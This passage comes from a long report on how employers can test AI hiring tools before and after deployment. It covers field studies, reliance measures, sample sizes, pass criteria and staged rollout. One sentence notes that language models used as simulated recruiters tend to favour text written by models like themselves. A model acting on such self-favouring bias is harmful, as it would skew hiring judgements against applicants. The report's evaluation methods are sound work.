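| High | 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Low | 50 | 20 (40%) | 5 | 4 (80%) |

The tool is useful, because 60% of its high scorers are suitable and only 40% of its low scorers are. But the employer sees only the last column, in which low scorers do better, and might conclude that the tool gives higher scores to less suitable people. The recruiter picked the best of the low scorers, so their success is weak evidence about the 45 who were turned away. The employer also can't calculate the true positive rate, which is 22 out of 50, or 44%, without knowing that 28 suitable people were rejected.

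If the employer hired at random from each group, it would see success rates of about 60% and 40% and could estimate how many suitable people it had missed, but few employers would agree to do this.

In the micro1 study, Aka and colleagues used the records of 4,372 past candidates to test how much the AI report improves predictions of who passes the final interview. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen candidate who passed had a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen one who failed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the report raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other jobs. But every candidate in the sample had already got past a recruiter. The researchers acknowledge that the figures do not apply to the full pool of applicants, for which they could be too high or too low.

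A randomised trial avoids part of the problem by comparing whole groups of applicants. Jabarian and Henkel could count how many of the people assigned to each interviewer were in a job a month later, without knowing how the rejected applicants would have done. Their result shows which process led to more hires who stayed, but not how many suitable people either process turned away. The micro1 trials have the same gap, because hiring managers interviewed only the people recruiters had shortlisted.

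Another approach is to interview some people whom recruiters would have rejected, which lets the employer find out whether the recruiters were right. Aka and colleagues cite an experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill in which a résumé-screening algorithm selected candidates better than human reviewers did and led to more interviews for people with unusual backgrounds.

In the trial of one-way interviews, professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool each scored 1,019 interviews. Twelve months later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn, whether or not the employer had hired them. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was.

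This avoids the problem of selective labels, but it measures whether applicants found a job somewhere rather than how well they would do this one. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool, so its scores may partly predict which applicants the same software recommended elsewhere. The trial also compared the tool alone with recruiters alone, so it does not show whether recruiters would have predicted better after seeing the tool's scores.

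### Managers who overrode the test

The best-known evidence on managers overriding hiring tests comes from employers' records. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced job tests. The tests produced a recommendation about each applicant, which managers could override. Hoffman describes the findings in *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview published by the economics consultancy Analysis Group. New hires stayed longer after the firms introduced the tests, but managers who often overrode the recommendations tended to hire people who left sooner.

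Managers know things a test doesn't measure, such as how an applicant behaved in the interview, so they may be right to override it. To check this, the researchers compared managers who had similar applicants but overrode the test at different rates.

Suppose that people hired on the test's recommendation stay 12 months on average. One manager overrides the test for 1 hire in 10 and another for 5 in 10. If each override reflects useful private information and lengthens the stay by two months, the two managers' hires will stay 12.2 and 13 months on average. If each override is a mistake and shortens the stay by two months, the averages will be 11.8 and 11. The records resembled the second case, so either private information was not the main reason for managers' overrides, or it was not good enough to make up for their errors.

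This method also doesn't require knowing how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, but it depends on the managers having similar applicants. A manager with few good applicants might override more often and make worse hires, even with perfect judgement.

The result is an average, and Hoffman says it did not hold for every manager, so a firm that banned overrides might prevent some good ones. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, and a manager might reasonably accept a shorter stay from a more productive person. The researchers also looked at productivity, but only where firms had records of it.

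### Recruiters who choose when to look

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Recruiters checked the recommendations for 37,070 of them and relied on manual search for the other 21,695.

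The table gives the impact ratio for women, among all the people whose CVs were available.

| Candidates | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| Contacted after manual search only | 0.81 |
| The tool's top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.70 |
| Contacted when recruiters checked the recommendations | 0.85 |
| – of these, people from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| – of these, people found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

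Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the tool together produce the fairest lists, and that looking at the recommendations improves later searches. The records are consistent with this but can't establish it, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use the tool for. For instance, they might have used it more often in occupations where more women had suitable CVs, which would make the ratio higher for those vacancies even if the recommendations had no effect.

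The published figures suggest that something like this did happen. The software produced recommendations for every vacancy, including those where the recruiter didn't look at them. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them, which implies roughly 0.68 for the others. The recruiters' choice can't have changed what the software recommended, so the two sets of vacancies must have differed to begin with. The difference in ratio, about 0.03, is most of the 0.04 by which the combined process beat manual search.

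The improvement in later searches has another possible explanation. The tool's list was mostly men, so a recruiter who had already contacted the best of them would have had fewer suitable men left to find. Women would then have made up a larger share of the remaining candidates, even if the recruiter had learned nothing from the list.

A ratio closer to 1 is not necessarily fairer, either. The ratio counts everyone in the database, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if recruiters treated every electrician alike. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired, and 71% of the people recruiters contacted never replied. Replies would be a poor substitute for hiring data anyway. Zhao and Wei point out that behaviour on such platforms reflects the combined effect of whether people are qualified, whether they want the job and whether they saw it.

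### How this compares with the laboratory

Field and laboratory results are most consistent on overrides. In Peng's experiment, people lost more by rejecting correct recommendations than they gained by catching errors, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode even a perfect tool. Those participants were spending about an hour on a stranger's task, but Hoffman's managers were choosing real employees, and many of them still did worse when they departed from the test. Experience and real consequences may therefore not be enough to prevent harmful overrides.

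The Jobindex recruiters look better on bias than the participants in Wilson's experiment, who mostly adopted the tool's racial preference. The people they contacted from the recommended list had a ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the tool's top choices. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in its search results, so recruiters seem to have chosen on grounds other than gender and improved the gender balance as a by-product. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have been aiming for diversity, which seems less likely. The recruiters also had far more opportunities to depart from the tool than the single tied decision in Wilson's experiment.

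None of these field studies shows complementarity. The voice agent never made hiring decisions itself, and no group at micro1 had a shortlist chosen by the AI's ratings alone. In the one-way interview trial, no recruiters used the tool's scores. The Jobindex study covers people alone, the tool alone and the two together, but only for the gender ratio, not candidate quality. Field trials have shown that people can do better with a tool than without one. This is the easier half of complementarity, which also requires them to do better than the tool alone.

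Some of the largest effects in real recruitment could not have appeared in the laboratory experiments. Participants judged a fixed set of candidates, so the experiments could not have detected that three quarters of applicants would refuse an interview. Participants with a tool always saw its advice, whereas Jobindex recruiters skipped it for more than a third of vacancies. An hour-long experiment also gives people little time to get into the habit of overriding the tool, and the candidates whom participants chose were not actually hired.

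### Using field evidence before deployment

An employer that has not yet deployed a tool has no records of its own staff using it, so it has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, which may not apply. At micro1, the AI report improved predictions more than twice as much for junior jobs as for others, and Aka and colleagues think their results are close to the best such interviews can achieve. The Philippine result comes from a company that hires continuously and makes an offer to everyone who scores above a threshold. In a firm with one vacancy, an extra offer to one applicant would mean one fewer for another.

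Results can also go out of date even if the tool doesn't change. Jobindex did not retrain its model during the 27 months, but the ratio for its top recommendations rose, probably because the mix of people in the database changed. A test in the first week would also have missed a change among recruiters, whose contacts became more balanced in the vacancies where they checked the recommendations, perhaps because they were learning the tool's weaknesses.

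Running a new trial takes time and many applicants. Job offer rates in the Philippine trial differed by about 1 percentage point, and an employer would need about 12,400 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Measuring job performance takes even longer, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by the time a year's results are in.

A field trial is also a deployment for the applicants in it. If the tool wrongly rejects suitable applicants, they lose real job opportunities while the employer collects evidence. A staged rollout can limit how many people this affects, but the employer can't use it to find out beforehand whether the first stage is safe.

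## What a test before deployment should measure, and how

An employer can learn a good deal about a hiring tool before it affects any real applicant by having its own recruiters judge test candidates with and without it. Published frameworks supply parts of such a test. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) recommends cheap tests of the AI alone for basic screening, simulated users while the design is still changing, and real participants for systems close to deployment. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) specifies the baseline that people working with an AI have to beat. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compare people alone, AI alone, and people with AI when some outcomes cannot be observed.

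These three deal with AI in general, or with software, medicine and the courts, so many of the details for recruiting have to come from the experiments on hiring tools. The table marks those details as inferences.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision, users, interface and workload | Zhao and Wei on matching evidence to claims; the rest inferred |
| 2. Choose a ground truth | Zhao and Wei on the flaws of common choices; the combination inferred |
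| 3. Randomise cases to advice or no advice | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
| 4. Compare people, tool, and people with the tool | Khosravi and Huo |
| 5. Plant known errors and biases | Inferred from the experiments with biased advice |
| 6. Measure reliance on good and bad advice separately | Research on reliance |
| 7. Set the sample size and pass criteria in advance | Khosravi and Huo for accuracy; the rest inferred |
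| 8. Run the tool unseen, then introduce it in stages | Inferred |
| 9. Retest after changes | Inferred |

### The decision and the people who make it

The test plan should name one decision, such as which 20 of 400 applicants for a supervisor's job a store manager will interview. Zhao and Wei argue that a result supports claims only about what the evaluator tested. A tool can be accurate when it assesses one candidate for one job and still produce a ranked list that omits the right people, and even a good list may not lead to better hires.

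The participants should be the people who will use the tool, which here means store managers, not the head-office staff who chose the software. This is rare in research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used lay participants.

Participants also need the final screen, wording and instructions, and a realistic workload. A manager who normally reviews 150 applications in an afternoon will probably check 20 test applications far more carefully.

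### A ground truth, and its flaws

To call a decision right or wrong, the evaluator needs some independent judgement of who is suitable. Every available source has a flaw.

| Source | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Invented pairs in which one candidate has all the other's qualifications and more | Leaves out difficult trade-offs |
| Ratings by several experts | Experts may share the recruiters' prejudices |
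| Scores on a skills test | Covers only one ability |
| Hiring managers' verdicts after interviews | Exist only for people who got an interview |
| Performance of past employees | Exists only for people the employer hired (selective labels) |

Zhao and Wei warn against assuming that a tool is right whenever it agrees with a recruiter. By that measure, a tool that copied a prejudiced recruiter would look perfect.

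A reasonable compromise is to use invented pairs for part of the test and experts' ratings for the rest, and to report the two results separately. The experts should work independently, without seeing names or the tool's output. If the results differ greatly, the employer should find out why before trusting either.

Random mistakes in the ground truth make real differences look smaller. Suppose the experts wrongly classify 10% of candidates at random. A recruiter with a true accuracy of *p* will have a measured accuracy of 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, so a true improvement of 5 points will look like 4. Systematic mistakes do more damage. If the experts underrate women, recruiters who do the same will seem accurate, and a larger sample won't correct this.

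### Advice for some cases and not for others

A computer should randomly select which cases come with the tool's advice, because recruiters who choose for themselves may use the tool mostly for difficult vacancies. When recruiters choose from a slate of candidates, the tool should give advice on all of them or none, because advice about one candidate affects the others' chances. Each slate should go to some recruiters with advice and to others without it, so that both conditions cover the same candidates.

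Testing the tool alone, the third part of the three-way comparison, takes almost no extra work because the evaluator can record the tool's own choice for every slate. Without it, a test could show that the tool helps people but miss that the tool does better alone. In the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

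Khosravi and Huo recommend keeping a person and an AI together only if they beat both the person alone and the AI alone by margins chosen in advance. They reanalysed six clinical settings in which clinicians did better with an AI's help than without it, and in all six the AI alone did better still. A hospital that compared only assisted with unassisted clinicians would have approved all six arrangements.

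The requirement to beat both alternatives also determines the sample. For an 80% chance that both comparisons succeed at 5% significance, their formula gives

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance / (gain − required margin)²

for each comparison, and the test needs the larger *n*. Suppose the required margin is zero. Recruiters with the tool beat recruiters alone by 5 points, and the two get different results on 30% of candidates, which makes the variance about 0.30. Recruiters with the tool beat the tool alone by 2 points and get different results on 20% of candidates. The first comparison needs about 1,030 candidates and the second about 4,280. An employer that planned only for the first would probably not be able to tell whether its recruiters added anything to the tool.

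Khosravi and Huo also propose a way to save expert time by having recruiters working alone judge only some of the candidates. The evaluator gives each case a known chance of getting such a judgement, higher where the recruiter's verdict is hard to predict and lower where it is obvious, as with an applicant who lacks a required licence. When the analysis uses these judgements to correct the predictions, a case that had a one-in-five chance gets five times the weight. The method works best when one of the two comparisons is much harder to settle than the other, and it can do worse than standard methods when they are about equally hard.

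### Planted errors

A short test of a good tool will include far too few errors to estimate how often a recruiter catches them. If the tool is right 95% of the time, a recruiter who judges 40 candidates will see about two errors. The evaluator can add more errors to the test, then use the tool's real accuracy to calculate what the result would be in normal use.

Suppose 10 of the 40 recommendations in the test are wrong, and recruiters end up with the right decision in 30% of those cases and 94% of the others. If the tool's real accuracy is 95%, assisted accuracy in normal use will be about 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 30% = 90.8%. The share of right decisions in the test itself would be 78%.

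This calculation assumes that recruiters treat each recommendation the same way however many errors they have seen. But they may become suspicious of a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time. Testing a second group, with only two or three planted errors per recruiter, would show whether the number of errors changes how recruiters treat the recommendations.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, which the evaluator can collect by testing the tool alone, and should range from trivial to serious. To test for bias, the evaluator needs versions of the advice that favour each group in turn, with both close decisions and clear mistakes, for the reasons shown by the experiments with biased advice.

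### Separating good reliance from bad

A count of how often people follow a tool's right and wrong advice includes choices they would have made without the advice. About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed avoid this by using two newer measures, which count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the tool's.

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the tool was right.
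- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the tool was wrong.

Suppose a recruiter is initially wrong about 20 candidates and the tool is right. After seeing the tool's advice, the recruiter switches to the right answer on 14, so relative AI reliance is 14/20 = 70%. On ten other candidates, the recruiter is initially right and the tool is wrong. The recruiter keeps the right answer on four and switches to the wrong one on six, so relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 40%.

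To calculate these, the evaluator has to ask for a first answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. In ordinary use the recruiter usually sees the score straight away, and committing to an answer first may change how much the score influences them. So the main comparison should use the screen recruiters would normally see, and a smaller group can give first answers before seeing the score.

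Both measures also count bad luck as a mistake. If the tool judges 90% of a certain kind of candidate correctly and the recruiter only 60%, it is sensible to follow the tool for all of those candidates, but the measures will count about one in ten of those decisions as a mistake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

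They define reliance as the chance that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then calculate four scores:

- *R*₀, the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average
- *R*, the score of the ideal decision-maker, who picks the better source in each case
- *R*ₘ, the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did
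- *B*, the real person's score

From these they obtain two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

"Discrimination" here means telling good advice from bad, and has nothing to do with discrimination against applicants.

An invented example shows how the two losses differ. A recruiter and a tool disagree on yes-or-no decisions about 100 candidates, so one of them is right each time. The tool is right for 80% of the 60 candidates with conventional careers and 30% of the 40 with unusual careers. The recruiter follows the tool 40% of the time in both groups.

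| Who decides | Follows the tool on | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | 0 | 40 |
| Tool alone (*R*₀) | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker (*R*) | 60 conventional | 76 |
| Ideal decision-maker limited to 40 (*R*ₘ) | 40 conventional | 64 |
| Actual recruiter (*B*) | 24 conventional, 16 unusual | 48 |

The reliance loss is 12/16 = 0.75 and the discrimination loss is 16/16 = 1. Telling the recruiter to trust the tool more could recover at most 12 decisions, while teaching them to recognise the unusual careers that the tool misjudges could recover 16 without any increase in trust.

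The distinction has changed how experiments are interpreted. Guo and colleagues reanalysed three, including one in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more than they should have, but that lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also using their answers. An employer can run a small pilot to check whether its own tool outperforms recruiters by that much, before paying for a full study of whether they add anything.

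The ideal score is hard to estimate when every application is different, because a computer can find a pattern in any small set of cases. Guo and colleagues calculate a high and a low estimate, and an employer should do the same.

### What to record

The main measures below again use *a* for the tool's accuracy, *c* for the chance of a right decision when the tool is right, and *w* for that chance when the tool is wrong.

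| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Assisted accuracy | *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*w* |
| Change in TPR gap | TPR gap with advice − TPR gap without it |
| Change in impact ratio | Impact ratio with advice − impact ratio without it |
| Acceptance of right advice, for each group of candidates | Right recommendations followed / right recommendations |
| Acceptance of wrong advice, for each group of candidates | Wrong recommendations followed / wrong recommendations |
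| Override quality | Overrides that were right / all overrides |
| Time per candidate | Median seconds, separately for candidates the tool favours and rejects |
| Variation between recruiters | √[variance of recruiters' accuracy − *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*] |
| Change over repeated use | Acceptance of wrong advice in the last quarter of the test − the same in the first quarter |

In yes-or-no decisions, recruiters do better than the tool alone when more than 50% of their overrides are correct. Measuring review time separately for candidates the tool recommends and those it rejects shows whether recruiters really consider the rejected ones.

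In the formula for variation, *p* is average accuracy and *m* is the number of decisions per recruiter. The subtraction removes the variation that luck alone would produce. If each recruiter makes 40 decisions and average accuracy is 75%, the scores of equally able recruiters would still have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A manager should therefore not use such a test to decide which recruiters are bad at the job.

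Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that seeing the correct answer after each case teaches people when to follow advice. Real recruiters seldom get this feedback, and almost never about people they rejected. A test that gives it after every decision will probably overstate how well they will use the tool in practice.

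### How many decisions and how many recruiters

Fairness needs a larger sample than most employers would expect. Suppose an employer wants to detect whether advice changes the gap between women's and men's selection rates by 5 points. Half of the candidates are women, recruiters select about 50% of all candidates, and half of the decisions are with advice. For 80% power at 5% significance, the number of decisions needed in each condition is

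*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,270

That sample size is enough only if every decision is independent, but decisions by the same recruiter tend to be alike. If each recruiter makes *m* decisions with a correlation of ρ between them, the sample has to be 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as large. With 40 decisions per recruiter and a correlation of 0.02, that is 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78 times as large. The employer then needs about 11,200 decisions in each condition, or 280 recruiters with advice and another 280 without.

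Even a correlation of 0.02 matters, because at that level recruiters' own gaps between women and men vary with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Every recruiter judges both women and men, so general strictness cancels out, and the correlation reflects how consistently each recruiter leans towards one sex.

The number falls considerably if all recruiters work in both conditions, with different candidates in each, because their usual tendencies then affect both sides of the comparison.

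| Design | Recruiters | Decisions in total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, 40 decisions each | 560 | 22,400 |
| Everyone in both conditions, 20 decisions in each, lean unchanged by advice | 308 | 12,300 |
| The same, but leans in the two conditions correlate at only 0.5 | 370 | 14,800 |
| Everyone in both conditions, 40 decisions in each, lean unchanged by advice | 154 | 12,300 |

Agarwal and colleagues used this kind of design in their fact-checking experiment. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order. With 80,000 judgements, they could detect differences of 1.4 points. They could also check the result using only the first arrangement each person used. An employer should keep this check, because biased advice can influence later decisions that people make without advice.

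Two things increase the required sample further. If recruiters must choose exactly four people from slates of four women and four men, their choices are no longer independent, and the sample has to be about a seventh larger. Measuring a gap in true positive rates (TPR) uses only the decisions about suitable candidates, so if half of the candidates are suitable and the TPR is 50%, it takes twice as many decisions overall as measuring a gap in selection rates.

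Few employers have 154 recruiters. With 20 recruiters who each make 40 decisions with advice and 40 without, an employer could reliably detect only a change of at least 14 to 16 points. If the employer plants a bias large enough to move the tool's gap by 50 points, the same 20 recruiters are enough to detect a pass-through of about 0.3. The employer can then multiply the pass-through by the bias that an audit found in the real tool to estimate how much that bias would change recruiters' decisions. This estimate is rougher than a direct test because it assumes that recruiters pass on a small bias in the same proportion as a large one, but a small firm can obtain it.

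### Pass criteria

The employer should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results. With nine measures, each tested at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37% if the measures are independent. Without criteria set in advance, someone who wants to buy the tool can dismiss a bad result as a false alarm, while someone who doesn't can use that one result to argue against it.

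The employer should set the largest deterioration in fairness it would tolerate, and count the test as a pass only if the whole confidence interval is better than that limit. "No significant difference" should not count as a pass, because the easiest way to get that result is to test very few people. If the gap hasn't actually changed, showing that it has widened by less than 5 points takes about 4,950 decisions in each condition, before the adjustment for recruiters.

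For accuracy, Khosravi and Huo require the lower confidence bound to exceed the chosen margin in both comparisons. Because the hybrid team has to pass both, the rule needs no further correction for multiple tests. It may need adapting for hiring, though. If the law or the employer's policy requires a person to decide, the employer can't use the tool alone. Comparing the team with the tool then shows how much accuracy the employer loses by keeping a person in the decision, and how much of that better training might recover.

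A set of criteria for the store managers might therefore be:

- assisted accuracy at least 2 points above managers alone
- the TPR gap between women and men no more than 5 points wider than without the tool
- managers reject at least half of the serious planted errors
- acceptance of wrong advice does not rise by more than 10 points during the test

These numbers are illustrative, and an employer should set its own according to how much harm each kind of mistake would do. It should also decide before the test what it will do if the result is a failure. For instance, if managers accept too many planted errors, a redesigned screen and a second test may be enough. If managers decide less accurately with the tool than without it, the employer should return it to the vendor.

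### Predicting designs that nobody has tested

An employer that can't afford to test all three displays (exact scores, coloured bands and a simple recommendation) can use Agarwal and colleagues' method to test one and predict the results for the others. They define *V*(*x*) as the chance that a person decides correctly when a calibrated tool shows a probability of *x*.

The evaluator first shows recruiters exact probabilities and records how often they are right at each level. To predict their accuracy with a coloured band, the evaluator averages the probabilities of the candidates in it and looks up *V*, the recorded accuracy, at that average. In the fact-checking experiment, the three bands had average probabilities of 24%, 57% and 81%, at which people had been right 73%, 64% and 79% of the time. The average of these accuracies, weighted by the number of statements in each band, gave a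 prediction of 73.2%. New participants who were shown the bands were right 72.5% of the time.

The method assumes that only the average probability matters, not how it arose or how it is worded on screen. The largest prediction error shows how this can fail. The researchers predicted that people with no advice would be 67.3% accurate, but they were 68.9% accurate. This is probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people, who did better on them than the formula predicted.

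This problem could well be larger in hiring. The fact-checkers could search the web and the AI could not, and their unaided estimates correlated only weakly with the AI's. A recruiter and a tool usually read the same résumé, so they will often find the same candidates easy to judge. The predictions are good enough to narrow ten designs to two, but the employer should then test those two with recruiters.

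Language models that play the part of a recruiter can help at the same stage, since they can work through thousands of cases overnight. Kulveit and colleagues would use these simulated users only for screening and early design, because they probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness, emotions and variety. In hiring, they may also share the errors that a human recruiter ought to catch, because language models tend to favor text written by models like themselves. Testers could reasonably use a simulated recruiter to find a confusing label on a dashboard, but not to estimate how often a person would accept wrong advice.

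### From unseen use to real vacancies

After a tool passes the test, and before recruiters start using its scores, it should score real applications while recruiters make their decisions without seeing the results. This shadow use lets the employer check how the tool scores its actual applicants and how often those scores differ from recruiters' decisions, at no risk to the applicants. It can't replace the test because it doesn't show what recruiters will do with the scores.

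The employer can then provide the tool's advice for a random selection of real vacancies. The framework of Ben-Michael and colleagues is useful here because nobody will learn how the rejected applicants would have performed.

Recruiters can err by hiring someone unsuitable or by rejecting someone suitable. Suppose each condition has 1,000 applicants, *S* of whom are suitable. *S* is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same in both conditions on average.

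| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people hired | 120 | 135 |
| Unsuitable people hired | 80 | 65 |
| Suitable people rejected | *S* − 120 | *S* − 135 |
| Total errors | *S* − 40 | *S* − 70 |

The employer can't calculate either total, but the difference between them is 30 whatever *S* is, so advice has prevented three errors per 100 applicants. If the employer considers rejecting a suitable person more or less serious than hiring an unsuitable one, it can weight the two errors differently and *S* still cancels out.

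The same reasoning partly answers the question of fairness. The TPR is 120/*S* without advice and 135/*S* with it, so it rises by an eighth, although its level is unknown. If it rises by a quarter for women and a sixteenth for men, the gap between them could narrow or widen, depending on where each started. If women started at 20% and men at 40%, the gap in men's favour narrows from 20 to 17.5 points. If women started at 60% instead, the gap in their favour widens from 20 to 32.5 points. The employer can't tell which has happened without an estimate of how many suitable women and men applied.

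The result depends on several assumptions. Every case must have some chance of getting advice and some chance of not getting it, and which cases get advice must be random or depend only on things the employer has recorded. Advice must not affect the outcome except through the decision, so supervisors who later rate the new employees should not see the employees' scores, since a high score might lead to a better review. One decision must also not affect another. Hiring one person often means rejecting someone else, so an employer should randomise vacancies, not individual applicants.

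Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The judge agreed with the algorithm about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly. An employer that checked only whether recruiters used a new tool would count a similar rise in agreement as a success, even if the recruiters made just as many errors.

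The method can also compare people with a tool that has never made decisions, but it gives only a range for the difference in their errors. Suppose recruiters hired 200 of 1,000 past applicants without advice, and the tool would have chosen 120 of the same people and 80 others. Of the 80 whom only the recruiters chose, 40 turned out to be suitable, so the recruiters and the tool would each have 40 errors in this group. If none of the 80 whom only the tool chose were suitable, it would have made 80 more errors than the recruiters, and if all were, 80 fewer. Its error rate could therefore be anywhere from 8 percentage points higher to 8 points lower than theirs, which is too wide a range to support a decision.

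The preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) derives the width of the range, which depends on how often the tool would choose people whom the human decision-maker turned down. The bail algorithm was harsher than the judge, so in most disagreements the judge had released the person and the outcome was on record. The researchers could therefore show that the algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. A strict hiring tool is likewise easier to assess from an employer's records than a lenient one.

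Introducing the tool in stages limits the harm if the earlier test missed something. In the first stage, a second recruiter can read a random sample of rejected applications, without seeing the tool's scores, before the rejections go out. If the recruiter reads 300 and finds no clear mistakes, the true rate of clear mistakes is probably below 1%. The employer should decide beforehand how many mistakes would stop the rollout, and count them separately for each group of applicants.

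### Retesting after an update

Vendors change their models often, and a full test after every change would be impractical. The employer can start by running the new version on the old test cases. If it changes the recommendation for 2% of candidates, and people respond to each recommendation independently of the others, final decisions can differ for at most about 2% of candidates. This limit is less reliable when people choose a shortlist, because adding one candidate pushes out another.

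A small change that mostly affects one group deserves more attention than a larger one spread evenly across groups. Testers should run a new test with users when the screen, explanations or instructions change, or when the model becomes much more accurate. Each test should include some new cases that the vendor doesn't know, because the vendor could otherwise adjust the model to pass.

### Cost, realism and who should pay

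Even the cheapest design above would cost about $16,500 in recruiters' time, plus the cost of preparing the cases. Its 12,300 decisions would take 410 hours at two minutes each, and Dell'Acqua paid freelance recruiters $40.25 an hour. This is modest for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications, but a shop that hires three people a year could not afford it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest spreading the cost through shared platforms and standard tasks, which suits hiring fairly well because many employers use the same few products for similar jobs.

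Another objection is that people behave differently in a test. They may check the tool less carefully because no real applicant depends on the answer, or more carefully because someone is watching. An employer could mix a few invented applications into recruiters' normal work, with their general consent, and remove them before any invitations go out. It could also compare how long recruiters spend on each application in the test and in ordinary work. If they spend 90 seconds in the test and 20 in ordinary work, the employer should assume that they will catch fewer errors than they did in the test.

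Vendors and employers can each argue that the other should pay for the test. A vendor can spread the cost over hundreds of clients and knows what errors its tool makes, but it profits from a good result and doesn't control how clients train their staff. An employer controls its instructions and workload, but may have too few recruiters for a meaningful test.

The most sensible way to divide the cost is for the vendor to pay for a large test, which an independent evaluator runs with recruiters from several clients. The vendor should publish the results separately by type of job and user, because opposite biases can cancel out in pooled figures. It should also give clients the test cases and planted errors. Each employer could then pay for a smaller check with its own staff and instructions, followed by the unseen run and the staged introduction. If its recruiters accept far more of the planted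 errors than the recruiters in the vendor's test did, the employer shouldn't rely on the vendor's result.
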